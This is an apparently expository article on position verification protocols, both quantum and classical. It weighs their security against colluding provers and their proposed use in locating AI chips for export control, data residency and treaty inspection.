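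The classical links may be harder to arrange. Kavuri and colleagues expect that longer distances will require a clear line of sight, since buried cables rarely run straight. They think suitable electronics could bring the total delay below 30 ns even over many kilometres, which would make the region about 9 m long. But the Earth's curvature limits the line of sight between two 50 m masts to about 50 km, so each city would need either its own ring of verifiers or chains of relay towers, which add delay.

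A trusted station that close to the chip could already determine whether the chip is in a restricted location, which is the question IAPS poses for export control. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* reports that BIS has made one type of authorisation, for National Validated End Users, conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips have not left the intended country. BIS names delay-based verification as a possible method. In Singapore, a single distance bound of less than 1,980 km excludes Hainan, whereas the quantum experiments located their provers in regions 56 to 79 m long. The extra precision would help distinguish one building from the next, but it does not strengthen the link between chip and key.

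Quantum methods would be more useful where no trusted station is allowed near the site. Suppose a state accepts monitoring but allows no foreign equipment on its territory, so the verifiers must be 1,000 km apart, outside its borders. Colluders next to the verifiers could then defeat any classical protocol. A quantum protocol with a total delay of 250 ns could in principle confine the prover to a region 75 m long and 12 km across, but only about one photon in 10 billion survives 500 km of ordinary fibre.

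### Replacing the photon with a hard problem

Several protocols avoid this loss by keeping all the quantum equipment on the prover's side, so the verifiers send and receive only ordinary messages. *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification* (Liu, Liu and Qian, 2021) proposed the first such protocol, in which the prover makes a quantum state that even the prover cannot copy.

The protocol uses a function f that maps exactly two inputs to each output. Finding such a pair of inputs is infeasible without a secret trapdoor, which only the verifiers have. Verifiers A and B are on opposite sides of the claimed position, and one round works as follows.

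1. A sends the prover a description of f.
2. The prover's quantum computer applies f to a combination of all possible inputs and measures the output y. It is left with an equal combination of the two inputs, x₀ and x₁, that give y. The prover immediately sends y to both verifiers.
3. Slightly later, a random bit b arrives from B. If b is 0, the prover measures its state directly and gets x₀ or x₁ at random. If b is 1, it measures in the diagonal basis and gets a string d that has an even number of 1s in common with x₀ ⊕ x₁.
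4. The prover sends the result to both verifiers, which use the trapdoor to calculate x₀ and x₁ and check it.

For example, if x₀ is 0110 and x₁ is 1100, then x₀ ⊕ x₁ is 1010. The string 1011 is a correct answer to b = 1, because it shares two 1s with 1010.

The protocol must require y before b arrives, so that the colluders have to commit to a single y. Otherwise, a colluder near A could run the honest program twice, once for each value of b, and send both results to its partner. Both colluders would then pick the right result once they knew b.

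The security proof assumes that no efficient algorithm, even a quantum one, can answer both questions about the same y with a probability noticeably above 1/2. Liu and colleagues use this assumption to limit the success of colluders who share no entanglement. Suppose two colluders both answer correctly with probability p when they receive the same b. If one receives b = 0 and the other b = 1, neither can tell the difference, so both are right with probability at least 2p − 1. This cannot be noticeably above 1/2, so p cannot be noticeably above 3/4. Running many copies at once makes the soundness error negligible, but running them one after another does not, because colluders can use each round to share entanglement for the next.

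The assumption about f rests on Learning with Errors, the problem of solving a large system of linear equations that contain small random errors. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because colluders with unlimited classical computing power could simulate the quantum prover and use the standard classical attack. Kon and colleagues point out that a computational assumption in position verification has to hold only during the test. By contrast, someone can record an encrypted message today and break it years later.

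Colluders can break the basic version if they share about as many entangled pairs as the honest prover has qubits in its memory. The random-oracle version prevents this attack by hiding b in hashed strings. Both versions require a large quantum computer that corrects its own errors.

### Why the answers must be random

In *On the Equivalence between Classical Position Verification and Certified Randomness*, Kaleoglu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined why such protocols work. The classical attack works partly because colluders can agree on their random choices beforehand. A quantum computer can give answers that nobody can fix in advance, and a client with only classical equipment can check this using a certified randomness protocol.

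In the basic construction, A sends a string x and a question masked with a hash of x ⊕ y, and B sends y. Only someone with both strings can unmask the question. The prover gives it to the quantum computer and returns the same answer to both verifiers. Colluders on opposite sides can both unmask the question in time, but even if each has a quantum computer, their answers will usually differ. Kaleoglu and colleagues also prove the reverse, that any position verification protocol with classical verifiers yields a slightly weaker form of certified randomness, so designers cannot avoid the need for provably random answers.

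One suitable task is random circuit sampling, in which a quantum computer runs a randomly chosen sequence of operations and reports the measured bits. It does not require error correction, and researchers have already used a trapped-ion quantum computer to certify randomness this way. But the verifiers need an exponential amount of classical computing to check the answers, and the researchers considered only adversaries using the best techniques known today.

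The honest computer's running time is a more serious obstacle to locating anything. If cheating provers could run the circuit instantly, the uncertainty in position would be at least that time multiplied by the speed of light. A 10 ms circuit would leave an uncertainty of 3,000 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan.

### Two small devices in one data centre

*Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* replaces the quantum computer with two or more simple devices that share entangled particles and play a game such as the Bell test. The devices can be in the same data centre, so the quantum link may be only about 100 m long. Each verifier sends each device a random string. Each device hashes the strings it receives to get its question, measures its particle, and sends its answer to both verifiers. The verifiers calculate the score from one copy of each answer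 and check that the other copy matches.

Colluders outside the data centre can achieve a high score with entangled particles of their own, but they then have trouble producing matching copies. At the best quantum score of 85.4%, a colluder who knows both questions and one answer can infer the other answer correctly only 85.4% of the time. The paper proves a weaker limit that covers every score ω above 3/4: the copies must differ in at least a share

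8/9 × (ω − 3/4)²

of the rounds. At a score of 0.76 this is only about one round in 11,000, so an honest prover's links have to be more reliable than that.

The proof requires two geometric conditions. First, whoever produces the answer that counts towards one device's score must not learn another device's question in time to use it. Second, whoever produces the second copy must have to guess the first copy.

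Suppose A and B are 30 km from a data centre on opposite sides, with device 1 nearer A and device 2 nearer B. A colluder beside A must answer for device 1 before it can learn device 2's question, which depends on a string from B. If the devices need no processing time, any distance between them is enough. Otherwise, they must be farther apart than light travels in that time, which is 75 m for 250 ns. The paper suggests that verifiers could use standard network infrastructure, but slow links have the same effect as slow devices. If the strings and answers travelled through straight optical fibre, the devices would have to be more than 28 km apart. The paper leaves the effects of slow links and processing time for later work.

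A perfect score does not guarantee security either. In the GHZ game, three devices each receive a bit as a question, and the number of 1s among the questions is always even. The answers must have an exclusive-or of 0 if all three questions are 0, and of 1 otherwise. Quantum players always win, while classical players win at most 75% of the time. But any two answers determine the third. If one device is missing, a colluder beside the first verifier can play the missing device's part with a particle of its own. Colluders beside the other two verifiers wait for the two genuine answers, work out the missing one and deliver it on time. The verifiers can prevent this attack by also asking the other four combinations of questions, without scoring them, or by moving so that the information reaches the colluders too late.

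The paper proves security for two purposes. One is to show that each device is at its claimed position, which could be useful in a future quantum network. The other is to show that the devices are inside a protected area such as a data centre, though this locates only the entangled devices and not the GPUs in the next rack.

The rounds also have to run one after another. With verifiers 60 km apart, each round takes at least 0.2 ms. If a test needed 30 million rounds, as the basic Bell-test experiment did, it would last about 100 minutes instead of two.

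### Proving a location without revealing it

A chip's owner may be willing to prove that the chip is in a permitted country, but not to reveal which building it is in. Girish and colleagues show how to prove the country without revealing the building, using many existing protocols, including the f(x, y) protocol with a single photon.

1. The prover chooses an encryption key and sends the verifiers a commitment to it.
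2. The verifiers run a position test for every place and time on an agreed list.
3. The prover answers the test for its true position and sends dummy messages for all the others. It encrypts everything, so the verifiers cannot tell which answer is real. The dummies don't depend on the challenges, so the prover can send them early enough to arrive on time.
4. Later, the prover can reveal the key. Or it can give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its hidden position is on the permitted list and nothing more.

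The prover can also use the stored messages to prove where it was in the past. The work grows with the number of positions listed. A list of 500 approved data centres is manageable, but covering the contiguous United States in 1 km squares would take about 8 million positions for each moment.

Privacy makes the test somewhat weaker. If the original protocol is secure against colluders who share E entangled qubits, the private version is proven secure only against colluders who share E/2. The proof also assumes that the verifiers follow the protocol, though they may study the messages afterwards. A dishonest verifier could aim a challenge at a single place and see whether anyone answers.

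The method also works with purely classical timing if only one prover could be cheating. It might therefore work without quantum equipment for chips whose keys nobody can copy. But over the Internet, the chip's address and the route of its packets would reveal much of what the encryption hides.

### Uses that researchers propose

These researchers propose using position verification for purposes such as data residency, export control and treaty inspection, but none of their papers reports a field test of these uses. Kavuri and colleagues mention an experiment that implemented the main components of a scheme for advanced quantum computers. Kon and colleagues list a kilometre-scale test over city fibre, with several classical verifiers, as future work.

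Data residency rules require certain data to stay in a particular region. Kaleoglu and colleagues imagine a customer who sends personal data covered by European law to a quantum computing service and wants to know that the computer is in Europe. The customer wants to locate the quantum computer itself, so there is no separate chip to link to it. But the provider could run the customer's job on another machine, because the test uses its own random circuits. And no position test can show that the provider has not sent a copy of the data abroad.

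For export control, Girish and colleagues suggest proving that a GPU is running in a US data centre, and Kon and colleagues mention ITAR, the US rules on arms exports. Both uses need a link between the quantum device and the controlled item, which is missing.

Treaty inspection raises the same problem in a harder form. Girish and colleagues mention the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from the continent, and suggest proving that a given device is not there. Such a proof works by showing that the device is somewhere else, so it is worthless if the state can detach the answering device from the weapon. It also does not cover weapons that the state never declared.
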